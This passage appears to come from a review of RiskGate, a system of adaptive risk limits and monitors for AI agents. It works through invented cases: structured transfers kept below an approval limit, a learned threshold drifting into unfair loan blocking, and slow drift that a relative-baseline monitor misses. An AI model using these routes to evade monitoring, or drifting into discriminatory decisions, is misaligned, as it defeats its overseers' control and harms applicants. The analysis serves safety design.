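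RiskGate borrows these ideas but has no model of how the agent behaves. Its main theorem shows that an acceptable course of action always exists, but an emergency stop counts as acceptable, so the same would be true of any agent with an off switch. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak" and leave open whether tightening can keep a working agent within its limits.

### Two worked examples

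Marín and Chaudhary calculate what RiskGate would do in two invented cases. They report no measured detection rates, false alarm rates or comparisons with other systems.

In the first example, an attacker uses the agent to attempt five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. The adaptive index stays at about 0.91 because five transfers hardly change the mix of actions. A separate fixed rule on the sequence of transfers blocks the fifth, and the index contributes nothing to catching the fraud. The rule detects three or more transfers to one account that are each below the limit but exceed it in total. The third transfer already fits the rule, yet four transfers totalling $19,200 go through before the block, perhaps because the rule feeds a risk score with its own cut-off.

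In the second case, the threshold learner causes the harm. An agent screens 500 loan applications, and the learner gradually settles on thresholds that block more applicants from a minority group, although no single decision breaks a rule. Without intervention, that group's block rate would rise from 12% to 38% while everyone else's stayed at 12%.

The Autopilot intervenes at application 300, when the gap reaches 15.6 percentage points. A standard statistical test would have raised the alarm 108 applications later. But the Autopilot acts because the gap has passed a preset target, which is again a fixed threshold. A system that acted on such gaps this early would also sometimes tighten its limits unnecessarily, because a gap of this size would arise by chance about 15% of the time at that point.

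The index itself gives a poor warning. At application 300, it is forecast to reach zero after another 1,219 applications, but the fairness limit would be broken after about 181, because the two healthy margins hide the failing one. This error is dangerous because the warning comes too late, although Marín and Chaudhary call such forecasts conservative. RiskGate also tracks each margin separately, and those figures are more useful here.

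### How a learned limit can drift

RiskGate's threshold learner receives 1.5 points for a correct block, 0.5 for a correct approval, −1 for missing a harmful action and −2 for blocking a harmless one. If an action has a 40% chance of being harmful, blocking it scores −0.6 points on average and allowing it scores −0.1. Blocking scores higher than allowing only when harm is more likely than not. These scores push the learner toward loose thresholds, which is odd for a system meant to be cautious about fraud.

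The learner can loosen a threshold even though the Autopilot cannot. If the system wrongly blocks a long run of harmless actions, the learner will move towards a looser threshold, which then also applies to harmful actions. The list of candidate thresholds limits how far the learner can loosen it, much as projection limits a flight controller's gain. The feedback may also be months old, because a bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation.

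A baseline that keeps updating can also drift. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are emails to people outside the company, and a monitor raises an alarm if that share is more than 1.5 times the previous week's. If the share grows by a fifth each week, it reaches 31% after ten weeks without an alarm. A fixed ceiling of 7.5% would catch the change in the third week, but it would also raise an alarm if the company had decided to send more newsletters.

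RiskGate falls back to fixed, conservative thresholds when its learner becomes unstable. The fallback responds to erratic results and frequent threshold changes, so it may miss a slow drift. In the loan example, the stability margin stays at 0.833 while the learner becomes steadily less fair.

### Auditable rules or fewer false alarms

Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to always give the same score for the same inputs. An auditor can then rerun the policy on the logged inputs to see why the system blocked an email. An adaptive limit can also meet this standard if the operator stores the learned thresholds and baselines with every decision, but staff cannot know what the limit will be next month.

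Supporters of adaptive limits answer that a predictable rule can still be consistently wrong. Marín and Chaudhary cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which agents' behaviour began to drift after a median of 73 interactions. Fixed limits can also interrupt people too often, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many approval requests may approve them all.

An adaptive limit might reduce those interruptions, but none of these studies measured whether it does. RiskGate's Autopilot can only tighten limits, so it can only add interruptions. Any reduction has to come from the threshold learner or from a person who relaxes a limit, and relaxing limits is also where the system is most exposed to drift.
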